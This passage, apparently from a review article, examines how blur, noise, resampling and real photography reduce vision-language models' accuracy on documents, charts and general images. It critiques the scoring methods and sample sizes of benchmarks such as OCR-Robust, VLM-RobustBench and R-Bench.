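|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 70 | 76 | 88 |
| Blur (mean of three types) | 49.3 | 50.0 | 60.3 |
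| Noise (mean of two types) | 59.0 | 67.5 | 67.0 |
| Changed contrast | 63 | 57 | 57 |
| Pixelation | 55 | 72 | 79 |
| Changed saturation | 60 | 70 | 86 |
| JPEG compression | 61 | 75 | 85 |

Blur was the most harmful group of corruptions for all three models. Averaged over every corruption and strength, the models kept between 84% and 88% of their clean accuracy, but in their worst settings they kept only 57% to 64%. OCR-Robust's structured set shows the same pattern with different charts and questions. Contrast corruption harmed Claude and Gemini much more than fading harmed the models in CHAOS, which is another reason to doubt that faded charts are easy to read.

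Some of the accuracy lost under blur came from models asking for a better image instead of answering. Claude Sonnet 4 answered 45 questions correctly under strong motion blur and mentioned the poor image quality in 25 cases. Under changed contrast, Gemini lost 31 points but mentioned the quality only once. Users who would be warned about a blurred chart may therefore get no warning when the chart is damaged in another way.

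*Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) also found large differences between corruptions. At severity 5, Qwen2.5-VL's chart accuracy was 22.7% under blur and 23.4% under noise, compared with 62.9% under weather effects. Training the model to recover clean visual features from damaged ones raised these scores by only two to three points.

### Several kinds of damage at once

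A photograph of a crumpled page can be blurred, unevenly lit and distorted at once. Cheng and colleagues made a first attempt to measure such combinations, using GPT-5.1 on the text set at medium severity. They divided the drop under two corruptions together by the sum of the drops under each one alone. A ratio of 1 means the drops simply add up.

Pixelation and snow together lowered accuracy from 61.6% to 49.0%, a loss of 12.7 points and a ratio of 1.91. Snow may hide some of the strokes that a model needs to recognise a pixelated letter. Colour shift and snow together lowered accuracy by 9.2 points, close to the sum of their separate effects. Colour shift and pixelation together lowered it by slightly less than the sum of their separate effects.

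Most of the other ratios are too uncertain to interpret. Adding glass blur to colour shift and snow reduced the loss from 9.2 points to 7.9, although a third corruption is unlikely to have helped. GPT-5.1's clean score on these questions also differs by a point between this experiment and the main one. Only the result for pixelation and snow is clearly larger than such differences, and it involves the corruption that the main benchmark leaves out.

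Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *WildDoc*, used real photographs to compare documents, charts and tables. They printed pages from three existing datasets and photographed each one four times, varying the light, angle, creases and other conditions. They reused the original questions, so each model's score on the photographs can be compared with its score on the original images. The 20 models, most of them from 2024, retained on average 67% of their original score on documents, 65% on tables and 55% on charts.

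This supports the view that charts are fragile, but it puts tables close to documents. OCR-Robust may therefore exaggerate the fragility of tables by combining them with charts. Wang and colleagues scored tables and charts by accuracy alone, while the document score gives partial credit for nearly correct answers, which makes documents look somewhat more robust.

Some of the drop on charts may come from prompts or scoring rather than the photographs. GPT-4o fell from 86.7% on the original charts to 30.3% on the photographs, but CHAOS reports a score of only 72.5% for it on clean charts from the same dataset. People answered 97.2% of a sample of document questions correctly from the photographs and 98.1% from the originals, so the photographed documents were readable, but Wang and colleagues did not repeat this check for charts.

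Newer models still score lower on photographed charts than on photographed documents or tables. *DocIntent* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 92.8% on WildDoc's documents, 89.5% on its tables and 66.7% on its charts. The paper gives no scores on the original images, so these figures do not show how much the photographs reduced accuracy. Gemini answered 59.6% of the chart questions correctly in all four photographs of the chart, so it must have answered the rest correctly in only about 18% of photographs. This suggests that it mostly failed the same questions each time. Either all four photographs hid the same details, or many of these questions would have been difficult, or scored as wrong, on a clean chart too.

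Mild image damage lowers accuracy on tables only slightly. *TableVista* (Yang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) rendered tables for 3,000 questions in ten versions each. A random mix of speckle, reduced resolution, tilt and watermarks lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy from 73.6% to 70.8%. Splitting the table into separate blocks lowered it further, to 68.8%, even though the text stayed sharp. Blanking out cells that the question did not need raised accuracy to 84.8%, so finding the right cell in a crowded table was evidently a larger problem than mild damage.

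Restoring a photograph before asking a model about it can lower the model's accuracy. When Huang and colleagues ran every WildDoc photograph through five restoration tools in a fixed order, Gemini 3.1 Pro's average score fell from 83.0% to 79.5%. Tools that remove shadows or blur can also distort small letters. In Huang and colleagues' method, the model first checks whether it can answer from the original photograph. If not, it applies one tool at a time and discards any result that makes the relevant part harder to read. This raised Gemini's score to 84.3%, almost the same as when human experts chose the tools based on the question.

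### Reasoning step by step

Questions about charts and tables often need several readings and a calculation, so a model that writes out its reasoning should do better on them. Cheng and colleagues compared direct answers with step-by-step answers for three models. The table shows the results on the structured set, with the last column calculated from the other two:

| Model and prompt | Clean accuracy | Worst-case retention | Accuracy in the worst setting |
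|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, direct | 49.4% | 0.632 | 31.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, step by step | 76.1% | 0.594 | 45.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, direct | 49.7% | 0.555 | 27.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, step by step | 70.9% | 0.624 | 44.2% |
| InternVL3.5-8B, direct | 56.7% | 0.631 | 35.8% |
| InternVL3.5-8B, step by step | 61.8% | 0.652 | 40.3% |

Clean accuracy rose by 5 to 27 points, but worst-case retention changed by an average of less than two percentage points across the three models, falling for one and rising for the other two. Even the largest of these changes is within the margin of error Cheng and colleagues give for the direct answers. On the text set, retention rose for all three models.

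Whether step-by-step reasoning appears to improve robustness depends on the score. With reasoning, Qwen3-VL-8B kept a smaller share of its clean-image accuracy, both on average and in the worst case, but its Corruption Robustness Index rose from 0.660 to 0.739 because it was much more accurate on clean images. Its accuracy in its worst setting was also 14 points higher. Reasoning is therefore still useful for getting an answer from a damaged chart, but it is unlikely to protect the model from the damage.

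One explanation is that reasoning helps a model calculate but doesn't correct the values it misreads. A model that answers directly gets many questions wrong even on clean images because it cannot do the arithmetic in one step, so corruption cannot reduce its accuracy on those questions. Once it can do the arithmetic, each answer depends on reading several values correctly. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, GPT-5.4 had to compare 15.2 for men with 11.8 for women in a simulated photograph of a table. It misread 11.8 as 15.8, chose the wrong group and returned a figure from the wrong cell, although every step after the misreading was logical.

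For tables with mild damage, however, reasoning removes most of the errors. Yang and colleagues found that it raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 72.1% to 95.6%, averaged over all ten versions of each table, clean and corrupted.

Some systems crop the part of an image that seems relevant and look at it again as part of their reasoning. *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with two older 7B models. The models lost an average of 26.3% of their clean accuracy with cropping and 18.6% without it. But these averages include results on bird photographs, and a third of the image changes were adversarial attacks. For documents and receipts under the eight ordinary corruptions alone, the models retained more of their clean accuracy on average with cropping in three of four comparisons, according to the published scores. Clean accuracy was below 35%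 in all four, so this is weak evidence for or against cropping.

Training a model to reason about image damage may work better than general reasoning. *Robust-R1* (2025) trains a model to identify the type and strength of a corruption before it answers, and to reason longer when the corruption is more severe. It reports the best results to date on R-Bench, but it is still unknown whether this approach would help with charts.

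### Extracting the text first

OCR-Robust also includes two pipelines in which PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 extracts the text and a language model answers from the text alone. The same language models also answered directly from the images, which makes this a fairer comparison than most. The worst-case figures are calculated from clean accuracy and worst-case retention:

| System | Text set, clean | Text set, worst case | Structured set, clean | Structured set, worst case |
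|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.1, from the image | 60.6% | 53.4% | 49.7% | 37.9% |
| GPT-5.1, from extracted text | 52.9% | 39.8% | 26.4% | 21.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Thinking, from the image | 79.1% | 73.7% | 69.7% | 60.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Thinking, from extracted text | 65.2% | 51.9% | 48.8% | 32.4% |

The pipelines were less accurate everywhere, especially on the structured set, where plain text loses the bars, lines and angles that many questions are about. The pipeline with GPT-5.1 still had the highest average retention of all 18 systems on that set, at 98%, because it had already lost most of the useful information on the clean images and corruption could remove little more.

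On the text set, which should suit a pipeline best, both pipelines still lost about twice as many points or more in their worst settings as the same models did when given the image. Cheng and colleagues tested only one text extractor, so a better one might narrow the gap, but other extractors also lose accuracy on poor images. *DocPTBench* (2025) found that specialised document parsers, like general multimodal models, were substantially less accurate on photographs than on the original digital pages.

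Extraction can also hide the damage from the language model. Blur is visible in an image, but a table extracted from that image can have a wrong digit or a value in the wrong column and still be well formed. *MERIT* (2026) warns that a language model may then reason confidently from false data. An automatic check of the table's format would not catch such an error, so developers who use a pipeline for important numbers need a way to compare them with the original image.

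## Questions that depend on the image and questions that do not

GPT-5.1 looked robust on charts when it worked from extracted text because its score had little room to fall. A model that receives the image can look robust for a similar reason if it can answer many of the questions without using the image. To recognise such cases, researchers need to measure how much the image contributes to a model's score.

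VLM-RobustBench, by Saxena and colleagues, tests models on two sets of questions under 49 types of image corruption, including blur, noise, weather, compression, geometric changes, colour changes, hidden areas, resampling and added watermarks. MMBench mostly tests perception, for example by asking about the style of a picture or how two objects compare. MMMU-Pro asks expert questions in subjects such as art, economics and pharmacy, which require knowledge and reasoning as well as the image.

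The first version of the study, from March 2026, tested 11 open-weight models. A version for ICML later that year covered 15 models, including the proprietary GPT-5.4-mini, and reached the same main conclusions. The detailed figures below come from the first version. Unless stated otherwise, averages cover the nine models that answered without reasoning first.

### How much the image adds

Two measures separate what a model gets from the image from what it gets from the question alone:

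visual gain = clean accuracy − no-image baseline

relative corruption error = points lost / visual gain

A relative corruption error of 0% means the corruption did not reduce the model's performance. At 100%, the model does no better with the corrupted image than with no image, and above 100% it does worse.

Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, answered 90.2% of the MMBench questions correctly with clean images and 42.0% with no images, so its visual gain was 48.2 points. The most harmful corruption lowered its accuracy by 30.2 points, to 60.0%. Its relative corruption error was therefore 30.2 / 48.2, or 63%. Plain retention was 67%, which understates the loss because the model could have given most of those correct answers without the image. The corrupted images added only 18 points to its no-image accuracy.

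The table compares the two question sets. The no-image baselines, points lost and retention are calculated from other published averages:

| Mean of nine models | MMBench | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---:|---:|
| Clean accuracy | 88.2% | 36.0% |
| No-image baseline | 41.5% | 24.1% |
| Visual gain | 46.7 points | 11.9 points |
| Points lost at high severity | 4.6 | 1.7 |
| Retention at high severity | 95% | 95% |
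| Relative corruption error at high severity | 9.7% | 13.0% |

Which set is more fragile depends on the measure. MMBench lost almost three times as many points as MMMU-Pro, retention was the same for both, and MMMU-Pro lost a larger share of the points that the image had contributed. The smaller point loss on MMMU-Pro doesn't show that expert reasoning resists corruption better than perception does, because a completely useless image would have lowered scores by only about 12 points on MMMU-Pro, compared with 47 on MMBench.

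The visual gain on MMMU-Pro is small partly because models can answer many of the questions without the image. They score 24% without images, well above the 10% expected from guessing, and this accounts for two thirds of their correct answers. The questions are also hard, and the models got 64% of them wrong even with clean images. If the models had scored only 10% without images, the visual gain would have been 26 points, still far below MMBench's. The high no-image score and the difficulty of the questions both make the models look robust on MMMU-Pro.

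### Reasoning gives the image more work

If MMMU-Pro scores barely fall because the models make little use of the image, a model that uses it better should lose more. Results for Qwen3-VL fit this prediction. Saxena and colleagues tested two of its models in both a direct and a Thinking version. The table gives their MMMU-Pro results, with the average losses for the direct versions and the last column calculated from other published figures:

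| Model | Clean accuracy | Average points lost | Worst points lost | Accuracy in the worst setting |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, direct | 31.5% | −0.4 | 7.4 | 24.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, Thinking | 43.5% | 2.5 | 19.1 | 24.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, direct | 35.2% | 0.6 | 8.9 | 26.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, Thinking | 50.0% | 3.8 | 23.1 | 26.9% |

The Thinking versions were 12 to 15 points more accurate than the direct versions on clean images, but almost all of this advantage disappeared in their worst settings, where all four models scored between 24% and 27%, close to the average no-image baseline. Reasoning apparently helped only while the image still contained usable information. On MMBench, where the direct versions already depended heavily on the image, the worst losses were similar with and without reasoning.

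This differs from Cheng and colleagues' results on charts and tables, where step-by-step reasoning made Qwen3-VL-8B 14 points more accurate even in its worst setting. The difference may arise because the worst corruptions in VLM-RobustBench remove more of the image. The output of the Thinking versions is also partly random, so their scores would vary slightly between runs, but not by enough to explain losses of 19 and 23 points.

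### Which corruptions do the damage

A few corruptions cause most of the large losses on MMBench. The table gives the average points lost by the six Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 models, the ones with published results for all these corruptions at every severity:

| Corruption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Upsampling (enlarging the image) | 3.1 | 15.3 | 29.6 |
| Elastic warping | 0.8 | 7.0 | 25.8 |
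| Zoom blur | 1.1 | 5.9 | 12.2 |
| Solarising (inverting the brighter pixels) | 6.2 | 5.8 | 11.0 |
| Pixelation | 0.4 | 1.0 | 9.5 |
| Shot noise (grain) | 1.9 | 4.1 | 8.8 |
| Glass blur | 8.4 | 6.9 | 5.6 |
| JPEG compression | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Of the 1,197 combinations of nine models and 133 settings, 58 lowered MMBench accuracy by more than ten points. Strong upsampling, medium upsampling and strong elastic warping did so for every model, which accounts for 27 of the 58. On MMMU-Pro, only nine combinations lowered accuracy by that much, all involving resampling or geometric distortions, most often zoom blur.

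Mild glass blur lowered scores by an average of 8.1 points, more than most corruptions did at high severity. Strong darkening lowered them by only 1.6 points, although it leaves just a tenth of the original brightness. Darkening multiplies every pixel by the same number, which largely preserves the relative differences between neighbouring pixels.

The darkening figure is uncertain because another of the study's tables lists a loss of 4.0 points for the Qwen3-VL models alone. The 4.0 is probably an error, since strong darkening turned only about 3.1% of those models' answers from right to wrong, and accuracy cannot fall by more than that. Even a loss of 4.0 points would be only half the loss caused by mild glass blur.

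The comparison is also limited because "low" may not look equally mild for every corruption. But the OCR-Robust pilot matched corruptions by how much they changed the images, and glass blur and elastic warping were still far more harmful than changes in brightness or contrast.

### Doubts about the worst setting

Upsampling produced the largest loss for all 11 models on MMBench, up to 33.9 points. According to the published settings, it enlarges the image by a factor of 1.5, 3 or 6 with interpolation, which estimates new pixels from their neighbours. This removes no detail, so such a large loss is surprising.

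Shi found that enlarging images of small text helped Qwen3-VL-8B read it, but the same model lost 14.2 points on MMBench when images were enlarged by a factor of 3. Gemma-3-12B normally resizes every image to 896 by 896 pixels, so an enlarged copy should look almost the same as the original when it reaches the vision encoder. Yet the model lost 32.1 points at a factor of 6. Shrinking the images to 15% of their size, which does destroy detail, lowered its score by only 8.8 points.

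The software may have enlarged each picture and then cropped it to its original dimensions. At factor 6, only one thirty-sixth of the scene would remain visible. That would explain why very different models had similar losses, since none of them can answer questions about something outside the frame. The benchmark's largest losses would then come from missing content and provide little evidence about the effects of resampling.

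The published settings do not mention cropping, so this is only a guess that someone would have to check against the code that produced the images. Until then, the upsampling result is a poor guide to what happens when an app enlarges a thumbnail. Elastic warping and zoom blur do not raise the same doubt, and their results are enough to show that distortions can cause large losses.

### Why mild glass blur can be worse than strong

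Glass blur became less harmful as its severity increased. In Gemma-3-12B, the loss fell from 10.7 points at low severity to 5.5 at high severity, a difference of about 44 questions. The Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 families showed the same pattern.

The way the software creates glass blur may explain this. The usual method smooths the image slightly, swaps pixels with random neighbours and then smooths it again. YAMLE, a machine-learning library with code adapted from ImageNet-C, uses three settings: the width of the smoothing, the maximum distance of a swap and the number of rounds of swapping. As severity rises, YAMLE widens the smoothing and makes the swaps longer or more numerous.

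VLM-RobustBench lists only the smoothing width, which rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and 1.3. If the pixel swaps stay the same, the mild version leaves scattered, misplaced pixels, while the stronger versions smooth much of that scatter away. The "high" setting may therefore be easier for a model, even though it looks blurrier. The reversal would then result from how the benchmark defines severity, but it would also suggest that fine, irregular scatter harms these models more than ordinary blur does.

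### When the alteration changes the right answer

People would hardly think of some of the seven on/off changes as damage. Turning the picture upside down lowered MMBench accuracy by 10.3 points, more than all but three of the 42 corruptions did at high severity. Inverting the colours lowered it by 10.1 points, mirroring the image by 6.9, and converting it to greyscale by 3.2. Automatic contrast adjustment did not reduce accuracy.

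Some of these losses probably don't reflect model errors, because the benchmark keeps the original answers after the image changes. If a question asks which of two people is on the left, mirroring the picture changes the correct answer, and a model that answers correctly for the mirrored picture is marked wrong. Inverting or swapping colours can likewise change the answer to a question about a car's colour. Turning a picture upside down changes the answers to questions about "above" and "below", but it also makes faces and text harder to recognise, so the 10.3-point loss includes both real errors and correct answers marked wrong.

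A similar problem may affect the question types whose scores fell most. Averaged over the corruptions, scores on questions about image style fell 5.3 points, the most of any MMBench category, followed by questions comparing attributes, also at 5.3 points. Reducing a photograph to a few flat colours can make it look like a poster or a drawing, so a model that calls it a drawing is arguably right. Researchers could check how much this matters by having people answer the same questions from the altered images and removing those for which the original answer no longer holds.

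### Do displaced pixels confuse the patches?

Saxena and colleagues suggest that the models' dependence on patches makes them fragile. Glass blur and elastic warping rearrange the pixels inside a patch, so the patch no longer resembles those the vision encoder learned from, and its vector may be misleading. Interpolation could have a similar effect by changing the fine texture of every patch. Darkening and compression mostly preserve the arrangement of pixels within each patch.

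They present this as a hypothesis, and their evidence comes from the models' answers. Under mild glass blur, 10.6% of Qwen3-VL-8B's answers on MMBench changed from right to wrong, compared with 4.0% under strong darkening and 1.4% under strong JPEG compression. This pattern fits the hypothesis, but it would also fit others because the answers do not show where in the model the damage occurred.

Solarising and colour inversion did more harm than most geometric changes, even though they leave every pixel in place. Rotation and shearing move nearly every pixel, but neither was among the five most harmful corruptions for any model on MMBench. Qiu and colleagues likewise found that uniform geometric transformations lowered accuracy by only 1.1 points in MLLM-IC.

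The hypothesis would account for rotation if it covered only corruptions that move neighbouring pixels in different directions. Rotation moves neighbouring pixels together, so the edges and textures inside a patch survive at a new angle, whereas glass blur breaks them up. Inversion could harm a model because its encoder sees few photographic negatives in training. The common factor would then be how unfamiliar a patch looks, and moving pixels would be only one way to make it unfamiliar.

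The damage may also grow after the encoder. When Chandhok and colleagues tried to identify objects from the internal vectors of older models, corruption reduced accuracy more after the projector than at the encoder's output or in the written answers. The effect was strongest in LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT. The projection stage was more robust in the BLIP family, which connects image and language through a Q-former instead. A projector that amplifies small errors could produce the same wrong answers as an encoder that represents the image incorrectly.

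Comparing a model's vectors for clean and corrupted images, patch by patch, would help decide between these explanations. If the patch hypothesis is right, even mild glass blur should change the encoder's output much more than strong darkening does. If the two change it about equally and the difference appears only after the projector, the patches are not the main cause. Saxena and colleagues recommend adding warped, resampled and flipped images to training data. Their hypothesis would also gain support if training on one kind of local displacement protected a model against others.

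### How many questions a small drop represents

To save computing time, Saxena and colleagues used a fifth of each question set, which they give as 869 questions from MMBench and 532 from MMMU-Pro. However, the models' published clean scores and individual losses on MMMU-Pro fit a total of 324 questions, not 532. For example, Qwen3-VL-4B's clean accuracy was 31.5%, and no whole number of correct answers out of 532 rounds to that figure. If 324 questions were scored, one percentage point on MMMU-Pro is about three questions instead of five. The MMBench scores fit 853 questions, a difference too small to matter.

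With so few questions, the average losses at low severity are hard to distinguish from chance. The table shows how many answers changed in each direction, averaged over the models and corruptions. The last column estimates the 95% margin of error for one model under one corruption, assuming 853 and 324 questions:

| Question set and severity | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Points lost | Margin of error |
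|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MMBench, low | 1.8% | 1.1% | 0.7 | ±1.1 |
| MMBench, middle | 3.4% | 1.5% | 1.9 | ±1.5 |
| MMBench, high | 6.3% | 1.8% | 4.6 | ±1.9 |
| MMMU-Pro, low | 2.2% | 1.7% | 0.4 | ±2.1 |
| MMMU-Pro, middle | 3.2% | 2.3% | 0.9 | ±2.6 |
| MMMU-Pro, high | 4.5% | 2.8% | 1.7 | ±2.9 |

Typical losses on MMMU-Pro are smaller than the margin of error at every severity, but on MMBench they exceed it at middle and high severity. The largest losses on both benchmarks are far outside the margin, such as the 13.9 points that Qwen3-VL-30B lost on MMMU-Pro under strong elastic warping.

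Qwen3-VL-4B surprisingly did better on MMMU-Pro with corrupted images than with clean ones in 74% of settings. Saxena and colleagues take this as confirmation that the model relies little on the image. But its average gain was only 0.4 points, or one or two questions out of 324. All 133 settings are compared with the same clean score, so if the model happened to miss two or three borderline questions on the clean images, most of the corrupted versions would look better. The 99 apparent improvements are therefore much closer to a single observation than to 99 separate ones.

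The same model had a relative corruption error above 100% under strong upsampling and strong elastic warping, which would mean that the corrupted images misled it. Its published averages imply a visual gain of about six points, or 20 questions, and it lost 24 questions in each of these settings. The evidence that a corrupted image was worse than none is therefore a difference of about four questions. Dividing by such a small gain makes relative corruption error unstable, much as correcting for chance is unstable for a model that barely beats guessing.

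Chance may also exaggerate the mismatch between severity and difficulty. Saxena and colleagues found that a stronger version of a corruption did less harm than a weaker one in 30% of cases on MMBench and 56% on MMMU-Pro. They argue that these reversals reflect real behaviour because the random seeds are fixed, but a different sample of questions could still give a different result. If severity made no difference, random variation would put the three levels out of order in up to 83% of cases. Many of the reversals on MMMU-Pro are probably due to chance. The reversal for glass blur on MMBench is much less likely to be, because it is larger and appears in several model families.

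A real improvement in accuracy can still be misleading. In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models with 19 corruptions at five severities. They recorded how the models divided their confidence among the answer options, and whether a changed answer persisted as the corruption grew stronger. Mild corruption sometimes raised accuracy while worsening how the models divided their confidence.

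A model might give a wrong option 34% of its confidence and the right one 33%. A little noise could reverse the two and earn the model a point, although it has learned nothing new about the picture. A little more noise could reverse them again. Sui and colleagues chose questions whose answers respond to corruption, so such reversals should be more common in their test than in an ordinary one. Still, reversals like these plausibly explain some of the changes from wrong to right on MMMU-Pro, where models are uncertain about many answers.

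Using all 2,658 MMMU-Pro questions would shrink the margin of error at low severity to about 0.8 points, which is still twice the average loss. It is therefore probably not worth ranking mild corruptions by small differences in a single model's scores on this question set.

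## Proprietary and open-weight models compared

A proprietary model runs only on its maker's servers, and its weights, the numbers it learned in training, are private. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. Proprietary models have mostly scored higher on clean images, so they tend to give more correct answers on corrupted images too. It is less clear whether corruption reduces their accuracy by a smaller amount. Published comparisons disagree, partly because they use different scores and partly because most include proprietary models from only one or two makers.

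### Two scores and two rankings

In 2024, Li and colleagues ranked 20 models on R-Bench, the benchmark that follows an image from the scene to the model. Four models were proprietary, and the other 16 were open-weight models of roughly 7 billion parameters. The ranking is now history, but it shows how far the order depends on the score. R-Bench uses two:

absolute robustness = match(truth, answer to corrupted image)

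relative robustness = match(truth, answer to clean image) × match(answer to clean image, answer to corrupted image)

Each match lies between 0 and 1. The table gives the overall scores of six models, with their ranks among the 20 in brackets:

| Model | Access | Absolute robustness | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | Proprietary | 0.635 (1) | 0.491 (1) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Proprietary | 0.572 (2) | 0.430 (4) |
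| Gemini Pro | Proprietary | 0.571 (3) | 0.422 (6) |
| InternLM-XComposer2 | Open-weight | 0.564 (4) | 0.440 (2) |
| Gemini Flash | Proprietary | 0.550 (6) | 0.402 (10) |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | Open-weight | 0.531 (11) | 0.436 (3) |

Proprietary models average 0.436 on relative robustness, or 0.418 without GPT-4o, while open-weight models average 0.385. Li and colleagues conclude that proprietary models lead on absolute robustness and open-weight models do better on relative robustness, but the second conclusion holds for only a few open-weight models.

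Relative robustness is also a poor measure of stability because its first factor is the score on clean images. Suppose model A scores 0.80 on clean images and its two answers match at 0.85, while model B scores 0.60 and its answers match at 0.95. Multiplying these averages gives 0.68 for A and 0.57 for B, so A ranks higher although B's answers changed less. The published ranking omits clean scores, so readers cannot divide them out.

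For multiple-choice questions, the product is 1 only if the model answers correctly with the clean image and gives the same answer with the corrupted one, so relative robustness is the share of questions the model gets right both times. GPT-4o's published scores correspond to 339 such questions out of 495. It answered 385 correctly with the corrupted images, including 46 that it got wrong with the clean ones. Corruption can remove a distraction, but random variation in the model's answers probably explains many of these.

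### GPT-4o and five people

Li and colleagues also gave the questions to five people, who first looked at examples of all 33 corruptions. The human baseline excludes the highest and lowest results, so it reflects about three people. On multiple choice, the human baseline was 0.909, compared with 0.735 for GPT-4o. The ranking implies a higher GPT-4o score of 0.777, which is still well below the human score. The two were close on captions (0.425 for people and 0.414 for GPT-4o), and GPT-4o scored higher on short answers (0.712 to 0.678). Li and colleagues attribute this to open questions that people can reasonably answer in different ways.

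People's scores hardly changed with corruption strength (0.671 at low, 0.670 at middle and 0.672 at high), while GPT-4o's fell from 0.644 to 0.604. R-Bench uses different questions at each strength, so harder questions could explain GPT-4o's fall, but the steady human scores make this less likely. The human scores also seem inconsistent with R-Bench's definition of high strength as damage that can mislead people.

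Faults that arose during capture lowered scores more than faults added later by software. GPT-4o scored 0.578 when the problem was in the scene, such as poor light or movement, and 0.572 when it was in the camera. Its scores for the five later stages, from simulated sensor noise to poor enhancement, ranged from 0.614 to 0.657.

But people found the capture faults harder too. Their average was 0.077 lower on the two capture stages than on the later stages, while GPT-4o's was 0.061 lower, so capture faults overall were not especially hard for the model. On a narrower group of natural faults, which excludes blur and low resolution, GPT-4o trailed people by 0.096, more than on any other group of corruptions. That gap gives some indirect support to Li and colleagues' view that models' training data contains too little natural damage.

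### One maker's lead on documents and charts

OCR-Robust gives a more current comparison. Cheng and colleagues tested three proprietary models and 12 open-weight ones on its text set, which is mostly documents, and its structured set of charts, tables and geometry. The table shows all the proprietary results and three of the open-weight ones:

| Model | Text set, clean | Text set, worst-case retention | Structured set, clean | Structured set, worst-case retention |
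|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.7% | 0.920 | 71.5% | 0.860 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Thinking | 79.1% | 0.932 | 69.7% | 0.870 |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.7% | 0.799 | 71.8% | 0.717 |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.6% | 0.882 | 49.7% | 0.762 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking | 79.7% | 0.875 | 78.2% | 0.624 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 67.8% | 0.867 | 59.7% | 0.711 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 55.8% | 0.838 | 55.5% | 0.738 |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that proprietary models tend to be more robust. This is clearly true of Gemini 3 Flash but not of GPT-5.2. Six open-weight models had higher worst-case retention than GPT-5.2 on the text set, but only InternVL3.5-14B did on the structured set. Eleven of the 12 open-weight models also had higher average retention on the text set than GPT-5.2, which averaged 91%.

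On the text set, worst-case retention averages 0.883 for the four proprietary rows and 0.818 for the open-weight models. Most of this lead comes from one Google model, which accounts for two of the four rows, one with extended reasoning and one without. Excluding it lowers the proprietary average to 0.841. On the structured set, excluding it lowers the proprietary average from 0.802 to 0.740, still well above the open-weight average of 0.638. The structured set therefore gives better evidence of a broader proprietary advantage, though this evidence comes from only two OpenAI models.

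The difference between the two makers' models is too large for sampling error to explain. Cheng and colleagues resampled the questions and estimated that worst-case retention on the text set is between 0.745 and 0.841 for GPT-5.2 and between 0.881 and 0.950 for Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5.2's rank relative to the open-weight models is less certain. Llama 4 Scout's interval, for example, is 0.801 to 0.914, which overlaps with GPT-5.2's.

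A model can retain more of its accuracy than another and still answer fewer questions correctly. GPT-5.1 kept more of its accuracy than GPT-5.2 on both sets, but in its worst setting it answered 53% of the text questions correctly, compared with 60% for GPT-5.2 and 70% for Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking. On the structured set, GPT-5.2 was slightly ahead of Qwen, 51% to 49%.

The newer GPT-5.4 appears only in a small additional trial on the text set. Its average retention was 92%, and its Corruption Robustness Index of 0.840 implies an accuracy of about 65% in the worst setting. That is better than GPT-5.2 but well below Gemini 3 Flash's 74%.

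GPT-5.2 may also have had an advantage on clean images because it helped write the test. Cheng and colleagues used GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write each question and answer for six of the text set's source datasets, which supply 312 of its 482 questions. People checked the results, but a model may still do better on questions it wrote. If that advantage disappeared on corrupted images, GPT-5.2's retention would look worse than it should.

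### Little difference under noise

VLM-RobustBench provides little evidence on whether the proprietary lead extends to general photographs, because even its later version includes only one proprietary model, GPT-5.4-mini, among its 15. Saxena and colleagues give no separate result for it in their abstract. The largest loss they report for any model is 34 points, so GPT-5.4-mini lost no more than that. Their average across all 15 models reveals little else about it, since a single model has little effect on the average.

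Kang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Modality Fault Lines*, compared larger groups. Their test has 273 multiple-choice questions, each with text, sound, and a video or picture. They corrupted one of these at a time for six proprietary models, all from Google's Gemini family, and eight that they class as open or open-API. Strong visual noise gave these averages:

| Group | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with noise | Points lost | Retention |
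|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Six Gemini models | 80.1% | 68.5% | 11.6 | 86% |
| Eight open models | 69.2% | 57.9% | 11.3 | 84% |

The Gemini models were about 11 points more accurate than the open group both with and without noise, so the two groups lost almost the same amount of accuracy. Losses varied much more within each group than between the two. Gemini 3.5 Flash lost 15.6 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8.9, while losses in the open group ranged from 3.3 points for Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus to 15.7 for Baichuan-Omni-1.5.

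Other visual corruptions did little harm to either group. Strong motion blur lowered the Gemini models' scores by 2.0 points on average and the open models' by 2.6. Lower resolution reduced the open models' scores by 1.7 points but did not reduce the Gemini models' scores. These losses may be small because a model could still use the sound and text. Kang and colleagues also removed corrupted clips that people could no longer interpret, including 83% of the clips with parts covered up at the strongest setting. The noise results are more reliable because people rejected fewer than 12% of those clips.

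### The newest models are mostly untested

In the most recent comparison, *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, Kim and Moon (2026) asked models to predict their accuracy on degraded images and then measured it. They tested 27 open-weight models with 2 to 31 billion parameters and six proprietary ones: Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the Haiku and Sonnet versions of Anthropic's Claude 5.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra.

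One experiment shrank images in steps until each side was 1/32 of its original length. The questions covered text, chart values, object attributes and small details in large photographs. GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 began about 20 points above the average open-weight model and fell to the same level. At the last step, an image that was originally 1,024 pixels wide is only 32 pixels wide, which leaves little for any model to read. The two proprietary models lost more points because they started with higher scores, so the larger loss doesn't show that they are less robust.

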